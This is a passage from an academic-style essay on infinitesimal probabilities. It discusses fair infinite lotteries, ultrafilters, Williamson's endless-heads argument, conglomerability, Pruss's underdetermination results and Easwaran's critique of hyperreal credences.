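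To apply this to the lottery, we can take the finite samples {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and list the fraction of each that belongs to a given event. For ticket 1, the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... For ticket 3, they are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, .... We then treat each whole sequence as one number. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and any set that leaves out only finitely many positions counts as large. Tickets 1 and 3 therefore have the same probability, ε, and so does every other ticket. ε is smaller than 1/m for every natural number m, because every term after the mth is smaller than 1/m.

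The even numbers have the shares 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, .... The share is exactly 1/2 at every even position and slightly less at every odd one. If we count the set of even positions as large, the even numbers have probability 1/2.

| Event | Share of {1, ..., 10} | Share of {1, ..., 1,000} | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket 7 wins | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | ε |
| Ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins | 3/10 | 3/1,000 | 3ε |
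| An even number wins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| An odd number above 1 wins | 4/10 | 499/1,000 | 1/2 − ε |

### Where the choices come in

We could have counted the odd positions as large instead. The even numbers would then have probability 1/2 − ε/2 and the odd numbers 1/2 + ε/2. For any set of positions, either the set or its complement must be large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set must also be large, and the overlap of two large sets must be large. A collection of large sets that obeys these rules and includes every set that leaves out only finitely many positions is a free ultrafilter. Mathematicians use the axiom of choice to prove that one exists, but nobody can specify one completely.

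In *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, Kremer (2014) discusses how the probabilities depend on the ultrafilter. The choice of ultrafilter can change a probability by more than an infinitesimal. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up 1/11 of the numbers up to 99, about 0.91 of those up to 999, and 1/11 of those up to 9,999, and their share keeps swinging between these values. Drawing such a number can therefore be unlikely or very likely, depending on the ultrafilter. Benci and colleagues credit Kremer with a set whose probability can be infinitely close to any rational number between 0 and 1.

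The probabilities also depend on the choice of samples. Suppose we add the tickets in groups of three, starting with {1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4} and {9, 11, 6}. Every ticket eventually enters the sample, and all tickets are still equally likely, but even numbers make up only a third of each sample. The axioms hold, and the probability of an even number is 1/3. So the fairness of the lottery isn't enough to give the even numbers a probability of 1/2, which depends on adding the tickets in their usual order.

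Benci and colleagues suggest relying on what all the probability functions that fit a problem agree about. If tickets enter in the usual order, the even numbers are never more likely than the odd numbers and sometimes slightly less likely, so they think an agent may reasonably prefer to bet on the odd numbers. This seems a poor reason for a preference, because it depends on ticket 1 entering before ticket 2. If the order were 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on, the same reasoning would favor the even numbers.

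### Two alternatives to ultrafilters

Harris (2026), in *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers*, avoids ultrafilters by considering fewer events. The theory covers sets that repeat with a fixed period, such as the multiples of 5, and sets that differ from these by finitely many numbers. The size of such a set is

(its density) × ω + (numbers added to the repeating pattern) − (numbers missing from it),

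where ω is the infinite surreal number introduced earlier. The odd numbers above 1 have density 1/2 and lack one number, so their size is ω/2 − 1. Dividing by ω, the size of the whole lottery, gives 1/2 − ε, with ε = 1/ω. The even numbers have probability exactly 1/2, and so do the odd numbers.

Harris proves that this is the only measure of size that satisfies four conditions. The size of a finite set must be the number of its members, sizes must add, and the set of natural numbers must have size ω. Finally, for any q, grouping the numbers by their remainder when divided by q must give q sets of equal size. Without this last condition, the even numbers could have a third of the probability. Harris has therefore replaced a choice of samples and an ultrafilter with a simple assumption that people can examine, which is an improvement. But the formula doesn't apply to perfect squares or to numbers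 with an odd number of digits.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses hyperreal numbers and writes ω for the one represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, .... Ord treats a claim as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter. The number of even numbers therefore remains unsettled, because it is ω/2 if ω is even and ω/2 − 1/2 if ω is odd, and whether ω is even depends on the ultrafilter.

Ord also sketches a theory for processes that unfold over time. A survival function gives the chance that something still hasn't happened by time t, and Ord proposes evaluating it at t = ω to get the chance that it never happens. If someone tosses a fair coin once per unit of time, starting at time t₀, the chance that it never lands tails is

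1/2ⁿ, where n is ω − t₀ + 1, rounded down to a whole number.

Starting one toss later doubles this chance, and tossing twice as often roughly squares it. The proposal therefore needs a starting point and a unit for time. Ord suggests the Big Bang and the Planck time, a very short interval defined by physical constants. These choices are arbitrary for an agent thinking about a coin, although they often cancel out when she compares two probabilities.

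### What a thousand tickets are worth

Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, considers a prize of a million dollars that an agent wins if any of a thousand states occurs, out of infinitely many equally likely ones. With real probabilities, each state has probability zero, so the expected value is zero, the same as for winning nothing whatever happens. But having the thousand tickets weakly dominates having none. If each state has probability ε, the thousand tickets are worth

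1,000ε × $1,000,000 = 1,000,000,000ε dollars,

which is more than nothing but less than a cent.

As Benci and colleagues report, Easwaran thinks we can keep real probabilities and still prefer the larger of two events when one contains the other. This ranks the thousand tickets above none. But consider a bet that pays $1 million if one of tickets 1 to 1,000 wins, and another that pays $999,000 if one of tickets 1 to 1,001 wins. Neither bet dominates the other, since the first pays more on a thousand tickets and the second pays more on one. If each ticket has an infinitesimal probability ε of winning, the first bet is worth $1,000,000,000ε and the second $999,999,000ε, so the first is slightly better.

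Vallentyne gets the same answer without infinitesimals. To compare two bets, we restrict the lottery to a finite set of tickets. If one bet is better in some finite lottery, and stays better however many more tickets we add, it is better in the infinite one. In any finite lottery with n tickets that includes the first 1,001, the two bets are worth 1,000,000,000/n and 999,999,000/n dollars, so the first is better.

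By the same rule, the multiples of 3 are better than the first million tickets. Once a finite lottery contains more than a million multiples of 3, adding tickets can't reverse the comparison. But the rule doesn't rank the multiples of 3 against the multiples of 19, because we can always add enough multiples of either to put it ahead. Vallentyne accepts this and says that uniformity alone doesn't determine which set is more valuable. That seems right, because a fair lottery can give the even numbers either a half or a third of the probability.

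Vallentyne's rule seems better than NAP for someone choosing between finitely many tickets, because it requires neither an ultrafilter nor an ordering of the tickets. Vallentyne admits that the practical importance is small, since the standard theory's errors are infinitesimal and arise only when there are infinitely many states.

### An endless run of heads

In 2007, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that some possible events must have probability zero even if we allow infinitesimals. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let H₁ be the event that every toss lands heads, and H₂ the event that every toss from the second onward lands heads. The argument has three steps:

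1. H₁ occurs exactly when the first toss lands heads and H₂ occurs. The tosses are independent, so P(H₁) = ½ × P(H₂).
2. H₁ and H₂ are events of the same kind. Each is an endless run of heads at one-second intervals, and one merely starts a second later. So P(H₁) = P(H₂).
3. It follows that P(H₁) = ½ × P(H₁), and the only number equal to half of itself is zero.

The last step holds for infinitesimals as well as real numbers. To make the second step more vivid, Williamson adds another coin, whose tosses begin at the moment of the first coin's second toss. An endless run of heads on the new coin looks just like H₁, except that it starts a second later. It also looks just like H₂, which starts at the same time.

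Parker argues for the second step in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*. Parker assumes that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and that an event's chance depends only on those laws and local circumstances. Then two events that differ only in when or where they occur have the same chance. If an agent's degrees of belief should follow known chances, she should find the two events equally likely.

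Several philosophers have denied that H₁ and H₂ are alike. Ruth Weintraub argued in 2008 that they differ because the tosses in H₂ are only some of the tosses in H₁. Colin Howson pointed out in 2017 that H₁ contains one complete sequence of results, whereas H₂ contains two, since the first toss can land either way. Parker answers that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them in a model. Winning the lottery today is the same event whatever the winner has for lunch, even though we could describe it as "winning and having tuna, or winning and not having tuna".

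Benci and colleagues think Williamson mixes two ways of applying a model. If we count from the first toss, H₁ has some infinitesimal probability δ, and H₂ has probability 2δ because it contains two equally likely sequences. If we count from the second toss, H₂ has probability δ. The two events have the same probability only if we change how we count in the middle of the argument.

Parker seems right that this doesn't answer Williamson. It shows that an infinitesimal model is consistent, but Williamson claims that any accurate model should give both events the same probability because they are physically alike. A defender of infinitesimals has to reject that principle. Thomas Hofweber does so by denying that chances depend only on laws and local circumstances.

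Rejecting the principle is easier if the probabilities are an agent's degrees of belief. H₂ occurs whenever H₁ does, and also if the first toss lands tails and all the others land heads. A bet on H₂ therefore weakly dominates a bet on H₁ with the same prize. An agent who maximizes expected utility and never chooses a dominated bet must give H₂ the higher probability, however alike the two runs of heads are. The die agent preferred a bet on "face 1 or any edge" to a bet on face 1 for the same reason. Williamson's argument is more troubling for people who think infinitesimals describe physical chances.

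Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, object that Williamson and Parker assume the natural numbers label the tosses. We could instead suppose there are N tosses, where N is an infinite whole number in the hyperreals. Such a sequence behaves in many ways like a finite one. All heads has probability 1/2^N, and all heads after the first toss has probability 1/2^(N − 1). The second sequence is one toss shorter than the first, so we have no reason to treat them alike.

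Bottazzi and Katz are right that nobody has observed an infinite series of tosses, so physics doesn't require us to label the tosses with the natural numbers. But a series of N tosses has a last toss, and Williamson described a series that goes on forever. They acknowledge in a note that his description doesn't fit their alternative. We can use their alternative to model a very long series of tosses, but not to decide what to say about the case he described.

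### Regularity against symmetry

The lottery raises the same problem. Adding 1 to each odd number gives the even numbers, and adding 1 to each even number gives the odd numbers above 1. If shifting a set by 1 never changed its probability, the odd numbers and the odd numbers above 1 would be equally likely, and ticket 1 would have probability zero. So some shifts must change probabilities in both NAP and Harris's theory.

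Benci and colleagues imagine taking a ticket out of the urn. The other tickets now seem to have probability ε/(1 − ε) each, because each has one fewer competitor. But if we renumber them 1, 2, 3, ..., the lottery looks exactly as it did before, when each ticket had probability ε. They conclude that in an infinite lottery, the probabilities depend on how we match tickets to numbers. Parker, who thinks likeness should determine the probabilities here too, finds a gap in the argument, because learning that a ticket didn't win is different from removing it. The ratio formula therefore doesn't show that removing a ticket raises the probability of each remaining one.

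Another example uses one spin of a pointer on a circle. We mark a point p₀, then the point p₁ one radian further round, then p₂ one radian beyond that, and so on. A radian isn't a rational fraction of a full turn, so we never return to an earlier point. Let C be the set of all the marked points. Rotating C by one radian gives the same set without p₀. If rotations never change probabilities, the pointer is exactly as likely to land in C without p₀ as in C with it, so its probability of landing on p₀ is zero.

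Parker notes that this example avoids an infinite future and doesn't rely on any principle about physically similar events. It assumes only that a perfectly symmetrical spinner is possible. Someone who insists on regularity has to deny that possibility, and this denial is hard to accept from anyone who thinks a fair infinite lottery is possible.

Infinitesimal models can still keep some of the symmetry. Bottazzi and Katz describe a circle of m! equally spaced points, where m is infinite and m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. Every ordinary whole number divides m!, so a rotation by any rational fraction of a turn moves each point exactly onto another. These rotations don't cause the problem, because repeating one finitely many times returns every point to where it started, so no set can lose a point each time. Bottazzi and Katz also show that another model can give exactly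 equal probabilities to intervals of equal length, if each interval includes its starting point and excludes its endpoint.

This is probably enough symmetry for someone betting on intervals, but it may not be enough for a physicist. Bottazzi and Katz quote the philosopher Alexander Pruss, who thinks it may be better to stay with real-valued probabilities because "it is much easier to get symmetries". They reply that symmetry doesn't single out one real-valued model either, since the ordinary measure of length can be extended to further sets in several symmetrical ways. That is true, but those extensions differ only on sets too irregular to have an ordinary length, whereas infinitesimal models can differ on whether an even number is less likely than an odd one.

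Pruss also proved, in 2014, that regularity is connected with the Banach–Tarski paradox. This is the theorem that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces which, after being moved and rotated, form two balls the same size as the original. The pieces can't all have volumes, since moving a piece wouldn't change its volume and the total has doubled. The usual proof relies on the axiom of choice. Pruss doesn't assume that axiom, or that probabilities are numbers. He assumes that for every set of possible outcomes, there is a ranking of all its subsets that satisfies these conditions:

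- Any two subsets are comparable, and the ranking is transitive.
- Every subset ranks strictly above each of its proper parts. This follows from regularity and de Finetti's additivity axiom.

These assumptions are enough to derive the Banach–Tarski paradox. So rejecting the axiom of choice doesn't let someone keep both regular comparisons of all events and symmetrical probabilities for all events. Most mathematicians accept that axiom and therefore already accept the paradox, so for them the result is no additional drawback. An agent can also avoid the result by leaving some events unranked, as real agents do.

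### Learning which group the winner is in

The groups of three used earlier cause a different problem. Every ticket belongs to exactly one of the groups {1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4}, {9, 11, 6} and so on, so they form a partition. Suppose the agent adds tickets in the usual order and gives the even numbers probability 1/2. Someone will tell her which group contains the winning ticket. Each group has one even number and two odd ones, all equally likely, so whichever group it is, her probability for an even number will be

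ε/3ε = 1/3.

Her present probability is outside the range of the values she could have after learning the group, which violates conglomerability.

A bookmaker can exploit such a violation. If utility equals dollars, she will pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an even number wins. After the announcement, she values the ticket at a third of a dollar and will sell it back for 34 cents. She loses 15 cents whichever group contains the winner, and she could have worked this out in advance.

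This can happen in NAP even though NAP allows infinite sums of probabilities, because it calculates those sums from the finite samples, and the samples split some of the groups. The sample {1, ..., 12} contains three complete groups and the numbers 8, 10 and 12, whose odd partners are all greater than 12. These three extra numbers raise the share of even numbers from a third to a half, and the same happens in larger samples.

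Building the samples from whole groups would give the even numbers probability 1/3 and remove the conflict with this partition. But the tickets can also be divided into {2, 4, 1}, {6, 8, 3}, {10, 12, 5} and so on, with two even numbers in each group. Given any of these groups, an even number has probability 2/3. The unconditional probability can't be both 1/3 and 2/3, so every fair lottery on the natural numbers violates conglomerability for at least one of the two partitions.

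This proof assumes only that the tickets in any finite group are equally likely given that one of them wins, so it also applies to primitive conditional probabilities that treat the tickets alike. Kolmogorov's approach, which lets a conditional probability depend on the partition, doesn't help someone who uses infinitesimals, because each group has a positive probability, 3ε, and so the ratio formula determines the conditional probabilities. Anyone who thinks rationality requires conglomerability must conclude that no rational agent can regard all the tickets as equally likely.

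## Checking whether the extra detail means anything

A model with infinitesimals contains more detail than any agent has told us. Some of that detail reflects her beliefs, or the chances, and some comes from the notation. To separate the two, we can change the model in ways that still fit everything she has told us and see what stays the same.

### Four versions of the die

The die agent gives the edges a total probability of ε and the corners ε². We could replace ε everywhere with ε/2 or ε², or we could halve both totals.

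| | Original | ε replaced by ε/2 | ε replaced by ε² | Both totals halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All edges | ε | ε/2 | ε² | ε/2 |
| All corners | ε² | ε²/4 | ε⁴ | ε²/2 |
| An edge, given an edge or a corner | 1/(1 + ε) | 1/(1 + ε/2) | 1/(1 + ε²) | 1/(1 + ε) |
| One corner and one face against two edges, on two independent dice | About 2 to 1 | About 2 to 1 | About 2 to 1 | About 4 to 1 |

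All four versions rank every pair of bets with real-valued payoffs the same way, since the faces still come first, the edges second and the corners third. They also give every conditional probability the same standard part. For instance, the probabilities in the third row are all infinitely close to 1.

They differ only for two dice. In the last column, both dice land on an edge with probability (ε/2)² = ε²/4, and one lands on a corner and the other on a face with probability about 2 × ε²/2 = ε². An agent who has compared bets on two dice can therefore rule out the last column. But she can't rule out the second or third, so she can't tell whether the edges have probability ε or ε/2, because replacing ε with ε/2 or ε² doesn't change the result of any comparison between two expressions in ε.

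### Pruss's underdetermination theorem

Pruss (2018), in *arbitrariness and infinitesimals*, argues that the choice of infinitesimal probabilities is arbitrary even after we fix the number system they belong to. An earlier charge of arbitrariness was that nobody could say which system of hyperreal numbers this was. Pruss thinks that charge fails because we can define some suitable systems unambiguously, including the surreal numbers and a hyperreal field that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah described in 2004.

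His proof generalizes the last column of the table. Any probability x is the sum of its standard part s(x) and an infinitesimal remainder i(x), which may be zero. Suppose P gives some event a probability that isn't a real number. Choose any positive real number r other than 1, and define a new measure Q by

Q(A) = s(P(A)) + r × i(P(A)).

P is additive, and so are its standard parts and remainders, so Q is additive too. Q also keeps P's order. If P(A) is less than P(B) and their standard parts differ, no infinitesimal can reverse the order. If their standard parts are equal instead, A has the smaller remainder, and it still does after we multiply both remainders by r. The same reasoning applies to sums of probabilities with real weights, such as the expected utility of a bet with finitely many real payoffs.

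So P and Q lead to the same choices between such bets and the same comparisons between events. Because they make the same pairs of events equally likely, Q has every symmetry that P has. They are equal wherever either has a real value and differ by an infinitesimal everywhere else. Since r can be any positive real number, there are uncountably many such alternatives to P.

We can't use real-valued conditional probabilities to choose between them. If a condition has infinitesimal probability, so does every part of it, and r cancels out of the ratio. If the condition has a larger probability, changing r alters the ratio by at most an infinitesimal.

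Independence is the exception, as Pruss notes in a comment. Suppose we apply his method with r = 1/2 to the joint probabilities for two dice. Each die then has probability ε/2 of landing on an edge, but the probability that both do is ε²/2, not (ε/2)² = ε²/4. The new measure leads to the same bets, but its joint probabilities are no longer always the products of the individual ones. This is why Blume and colleagues' strongest definition of independence requires only that some measure representing the agent's preferences has this product property. A modeller who insists on using such a measure can still replace ε with ε/2 throughout.

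### Can mathematics single out one measure?

Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, reply that Pruss's rival measures are worse than the ones he starts from. Hyperreal numbers are useful mainly because of the transfer principle, which applies only to sets and functions that mathematicians call internal.

For example, take a lottery with N tickets, where N is an infinite hyperreal whole number, and give each ticket probability 1/N. By transfer, these N probabilities add up to 1, as they would in a finite lottery. With r = 1/2, Pruss's method gives each ticket 1/(2N) and still gives the whole lottery 1, although N times 1/(2N) is 1/2. So the new measure isn't internal. Bottazzi and Katz (2020) call such measures parasitic in a companion paper, *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, because Pruss can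 formulate them only by starting from an internal one.

This is a good reason to prefer 1/N once somebody has chosen N. But the agent's beliefs don't determine N, and a lottery with 2N tickets has an equally good measure that gives each ticket 1/(2N). The reply also doesn't help with the die, because any assignment of hyperreal numbers to finitely many states is internal.

The same difficulty affects their answer to another of Pruss's examples. One spinner reports the angle at which it stops. Another doubles the angle before reporting it, so it reports 40° if the pointer stops at 20° or at 200°. Both spinners are uniform, but if every stopping point has the same infinitesimal probability, each reported angle is twice as likely on the second spinner as on the first. Pruss concludes that uniformity doesn't determine the infinitesimal probability.

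Bottazzi and Katz let both spinners report one of N equally spaced angles. The second spinner's pointer then needs 2N stopping points, each with probability 1/(2N), so every report has probability 2 × 1/(2N) = 1/N, the same as on the first. This removes the discrepancy only by giving the second pointer twice as many stopping points as the first. They would accept this, because they deny that a physical process has a single correct set of outcomes. If they are right, though, 1/N is a property of the model, and we shouldn't report it as a fact about the spinner.

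### Easwaran's case against hyperreal beliefs

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that no physical agent has hyperreal degrees of belief, or credences, in ordinary propositions, meaning those we can state without mentioning hyperreals or anything similar. His argument has four premises:

1. The physical facts determine an agent's credences. There is a function from a complete description of the world, an agent and a proposition to the agent's credence in that proposition.
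2. This function isn't so complex that the standard axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, leave its existence open.
3. Real numbers are enough to describe every physical quantity.
4. Those axioms do leave open whether any function takes real numbers as inputs and gives non-real hyperreals as outputs.

The fourth premise is a mathematical result. Given a single non-real hyperreal, we can define a set of real numbers too irregular to have a length. But if certain very large infinite sets exist, the axioms are consistent with there being no such sets. Kanovei and Shelah's field doesn't avoid this, because its definition works only if we assume the axiom of choice.

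Easwaran supports the second premise by pointing out that many people believe a computer could simulate any mental process. His premise is far weaker, since it follows from the axioms that there are many functions no computer can calculate. Someone could reject the first or third premise, but he thinks they would need a reason from physics or the philosophy of mind, and wanting every possible event to have a positive probability isn't one.

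Easwaran argues that hyperreal credences can't be defended as an idealization. Acceptable idealizations, such as a surface without friction, remove a limitation, whereas hyperreal credences add a structure that nothing physical has. He still allows hyperreals as a convenient way to describe credences, provided that theorists don't treat every distinction as significant.

The argument seems strong against the hyperreal measures used for infinite lotteries. It doesn't apply to the die, because ratios of polynomials in ε don't need the axiom of choice. Easwaran himself exempts ranked lists and Popper functions and leaves the surreal numbers for further study. For a finite model, Pruss's objection matters more.

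### Doing without the extra numbers

Easwaran thinks the demand for infinitesimals rests on a "numerical fallacy", the assumption that a single number must express everything about how likely an event is. On his view, an agent's state of belief includes her ordinary real-valued credences, her conditional credences, and the set of possibilities she leaves open.

Easwaran applies this to Shimony's argument about bets, on which an agent who gives probability zero to an edge landing should be willing to sell, for nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. He replies that her credence determines that she should buy below a certain price and sell above it, but not what she should do at exactly that price. She can then decide by considering the possible outcomes. Selling for nothing could lose her $1 and couldn't gain her anything, so she should refuse.

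He suggests two ways to define "more likely" without infinitesimals:

- A is more likely than B if A has the higher probability, or if A includes every possibility in B and at least one other.
- A is more likely than B if P(A given A or B) is greater than P(B given A or B).

On either definition, a particular edge is more likely than the impossible event. The definitions also allow for events that we can't rank, which helps with Williamson's endless runs of heads. An agent can say that a run from the second toss onward is more likely than one from the first, and that a new coin's run, starting at the second toss, is neither more nor less likely than either of them. She couldn't say this using numbers, because if two events have different numbers, any third number must be below the higher one or above the lower one.

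Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, shows that both definitions miss some comparisons. Someone picks a point at random between 0 and 1. Consider these three intervals:

- A runs from 0.1 to 0.2 and excludes 0.2.
- A⁺ is the same interval with 0.2 included.
- B runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and includes both ends.

A⁺ and B have the same length and both include their endpoints, so they are equally likely. If every possible event is more likely than the impossible one, then by additivity A⁺ is more likely than A, and therefore so is B. But A and B both have probability 0.1, neither contains the other, and each has probability 1/2 given that one of them occurs, so neither definition makes B more likely than A.

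The problem also arises without a continuous line. "Face 2 or any edge" should be more likely than face 1, because the two faces are equally likely and the edges are an extra possibility. Again, neither event contains the other, and each has probability 1/2 given that one of them occurs.

Thong doesn't think this objection is decisive, since a better definition might exist. Easwaran could also keep only half of his second definition, so that A is more likely whenever conditional credences favor it, but may also be more likely when they don't. That avoids the counterexamples, but he would have to admit that some of the agent's comparisons don't come from her credences or from which events contain which.

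Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, increases the pressure with four claims that can't all be true:

- Rational credences are real numbers.
- Numerical credences and relations between sets determine which of two events a rational agent is more confident in.
- If her conditional credences favor one event over another, she is more confident in it.
- There are two particular rankings of the events in a lottery on the natural numbers, and a rational agent could hold either.

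The second claim seems the best one to give up, since the bet on "face 2 or any edge" already puts it under strain.

### Two requirements and four models

Pruss (2025), in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*, asks whether any definition could do better. He wants to model objective chance rather than the beliefs of limited agents. He requires the model to capture every fundamental feature of probability (comprehensiveness) and to contain nothing else (non-superfluity).

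Suppose a fair spinner can stop at any angle. It seems 1.6 times as likely to stop at a multiple of 5° as at a multiple of 8°, because there are 72 multiples of 5° and 45 of 8°. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability zero to both. Primitive conditional probabilities can distinguish them. Given that the spinner stops at one of the 108 angles that are multiples of 5° or 8°, the probabilities are 72/108 and 45/108.

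| Model | Comprehensive? | Free of superfluous detail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary probability | No, because it gives the same value to a possible null event and an impossible one | Yes |
| Comparative ranking of events | No, because it can leave out how much more likely one event is | Yes |
| Infinitesimal probability | Probably | No, because the particular infinitesimals seem to reflect nothing |
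| Primitive conditional probability | No, if Pruss's new argument succeeds | Probably |

The entry for comparative rankings depends on what else could happen. If the world contains a fair hundred-sided die, we can describe an unfair coin by saying that heads is more likely than a roll of 57 or less, but less likely than a roll of 58 or less. If the only chance event ever is a single toss of the coin, we can say only that heads is more likely than tails.

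Pruss's argument against primitive conditional probabilities is that genuine facts about chance include comparisons between events, and that we can't always recover these comparisons from conditional probabilities. He considers three definitions of "at least as likely". We can test them on a coin that lands heads or tails with equal probability and is infinitely less likely to land on its edge.

| Definition | A is at least as likely as B when | Problem |
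| --- | --- | --- |
| Union | P(A given A or B) ≥ P(B given A or B) | Violates the rule for complements |
| Symmetric difference | Given that exactly one of A and B occurs, A is at least as probable as B | Not transitive |
| Partial version | A contains B, or A is strictly more probable than B given that exactly one occurs | No two different events are equally likely |

The union definition makes "heads or tails" exactly as likely as "heads, tails or edge", since both have probability 1. If two events are equally likely, their complements should be too, but the definition makes the first complement, "edge", more likely than the second, the impossible event. The definition still satisfies half of de Finetti's additivity axiom, because adding the same new states to two events never reverses their order.

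The symmetric-difference definition makes heads as likely as tails, and "tails or edge" as likely as heads. If the relation were transitive, "tails or edge" would be as likely as tails. But those two events differ only by the edge, so the definition makes "tails or edge" more likely than tails.

The partial version satisfies all the axioms for an ordering that may leave some events unranked. But it doesn't allow for a fair coin, because it leaves heads and tails unranked. Adding "heads and tails are equally likely" as a separate assumption doesn't work, because "heads or edge" is more likely than heads and so would also have to be more likely than tails, but the definition doesn't rank it above tails.

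When there are finitely many outcomes, a different definition avoids all these problems. We recover the ranked list from the conditional probabilities by removing supports, as before, and compare two events by the first measure that gives them different probabilities. In the coin example, heads ties with tails, and "tails or edge" ranks above both. This ordering is complete, transitive and additive, and it ranks every possible event above the impossible one. It may still differ from the agent's own ordering, because real-valued conditional probabilities can't represent her thinking that heads is infinitesimally more likely than tails.

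### The two half-circles

With infinitely many outcomes, no such definition is available. Pruss calls a definition canonical if it gives the same answers whenever we rename the outcomes and carry the conditional probabilities over to the new names. Any definition that uses only those probabilities and the relations between sets is canonical. Without this requirement, someone could define the right ordering as God's favorite among the complete orderings that fit, since such orderings always exist. The requirement rules this out because God's preferences aren't part of the conditional probabilities.

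Pruss proves that no canonical definition can turn every set of conditional probabilities on a circle into a complete, additive ordering that ranks every possible event above the impossible one. His proof uses a spinner whose conditional probabilities don't change when we rotate events. The first half of the circle runs from 0° to 180°, and the second half runs from 180° to 360°, which is the same point as 0°. Each half includes its starting point but not its endpoint.

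Suppose a canonical definition makes the first half at least as likely as the second. We now rearrange the points of the circle:

1. In the first half, mark 0° and every point we can reach from it in steps of one radian, going back 180° whenever a step would leave the half. Move each marked point one step forward. Nothing now occupies 0°.
2. In the second half, mark the corresponding points, starting from 180°. Move 180° to the vacant place at 0°, and move every other marked point one step back, so that one of them fills 180°.
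3. Rotate the whole circle by 180°.

The points of the first half now fill the arc from 180° to 360° without its endpoints, and the points of the second half fill the arc from 0° to 180° with both endpoints. Each point has moved by one of a few rotations, so the rearrangement preserves all the conditional probabilities. A canonical definition must therefore still make the first set, now the half-circle without endpoints, at least as likely as the second, now the half-circle with both.

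But regularity and additivity imply the opposite. The half-circle from 0° to 180° with both endpoints is more likely than the original first half, because it has an extra point. We assumed that the first half is at least as likely as the second. The second half is more likely than the same half-circle without its endpoint at 180°. So the first half with both endpoints is more likely than the second half with neither, which is a contradiction.

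If we assume that the second half is at least as likely as the first, we get a similar contradiction. A canonical definition therefore can't rank the two halves at all, even as equally likely. This rules out a complete ordering. It also makes a partial one hard to accept, since a fair spinner seems as likely to stop in one half as in the other.

Pruss needs only one possible fair spinner whose halves are equally likely. This answers the objection that fairness doesn't require equally likely halves, just as a fair infinite lottery can make even numbers slightly less likely than odd ones. If that spinner's likelihood comparisons come from its conditional probabilities, those probabilities can't be the rotationally invariant ones, and he finds that hard to believe of a fair spinner.

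The proof seems to show conclusively that not all comparisons of likelihood can be derived from conditional probabilities. It is less persuasive as evidence that conditional probabilities omit real facts about chance, because the contradiction depends on the assumption that adding a single endpoint to an event makes it more likely. Someone who doubts that assumption can deny that any such facts are missing.

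### Three ways forward, and what a modeller needs

Pruss describes three responses. We could combine models, for instance by treating both numerical probabilities and comparisons as fundamental, which he finds inelegant. We could look for another model, such as the conditional comparisons that Koopman and Hawthorne studied. To describe the lone unfair coin, this model might have to include throws of dice that don't exist in that world, and he is uneasy about that too. Or we could accept one of the drawbacks. We could keep ordinary probability and deny that the spinner is more likely to stop at an exact point than 0 is to equal 1, or take comparisons as basic and deny that there is any fact about how unfair the lone coin is.

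A modeller with a more modest aim can avoid this choice. Pruss's requirements are for people who want to know what probability fundamentally is, and he agrees that a model can be useful without meeting them. Physicists ignore friction and treat a fluid as continuous, although it consists of finitely many particles. Similarly, the extra detail in ε is harmless unless a conclusion depends on it.

The modeller can also report a class of measures instead of one. For the die, the class would contain every measure that puts the faces first, the edges second and the corners third, with the right odds within each tier. Bottazzi and Katz quote Pruss's suggestion that a family of hyperreal measures might escape his objection, but they think a single internal measure already does. The size of the class depends on what we have asked the agent, particularly whether she has compared bets on two rolls.

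If we take the agent's comparisons as basic, underdetermination is no more worrying than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale. Pedersen and Alexander do this, starting from comparisons between gambles and using power series only to represent them. Comparisons between events alone wouldn't be enough, because on a finite space they can't establish that one event is infinitely less likely than another. This reply works better for beliefs than for chances, because a coin on its own involves no agent who ranks gambles.

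A feature is safe to report if it is the same in every version of the model that fits the agent's answers. For the models considered so far, that gives the following checklist:

| Representation | Report as meaningful | Don't report without further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative ranking of events | The order, the ties, and any pairs the agent declined to rank | Particular numbers that fit the order; on a finite space, whether any gap is infinite |
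| Ranked list of measures | The first measure; how later ones break ties; with separate tiers, the order of the tiers and the odds within each | The total weight that a later measure gives to states in an earlier tier; the size of the gaps between tiers |
| Primitive conditional probability | The value for each event given each condition | That events with equal values are exactly equally likely; any complete ordering derived from the values |
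| Ranking function | Which outcomes are more surprising than others | Exact ranks, unless the agent has compared combinations of independent surprises |
| Infinitesimal probabilities, finitely many states | Standard parts of probabilities and of their ratios; the ranking of bets with real payoffs | The size of ε; infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities; choices that involve infinite utilities |
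| Infinitesimal probabilities, infinitely many states | Results that hold for every ultrafilter and every order of sampling that fits the problem | The exact probability of one ticket or point; whether even numbers are slightly less likely than odd ones |
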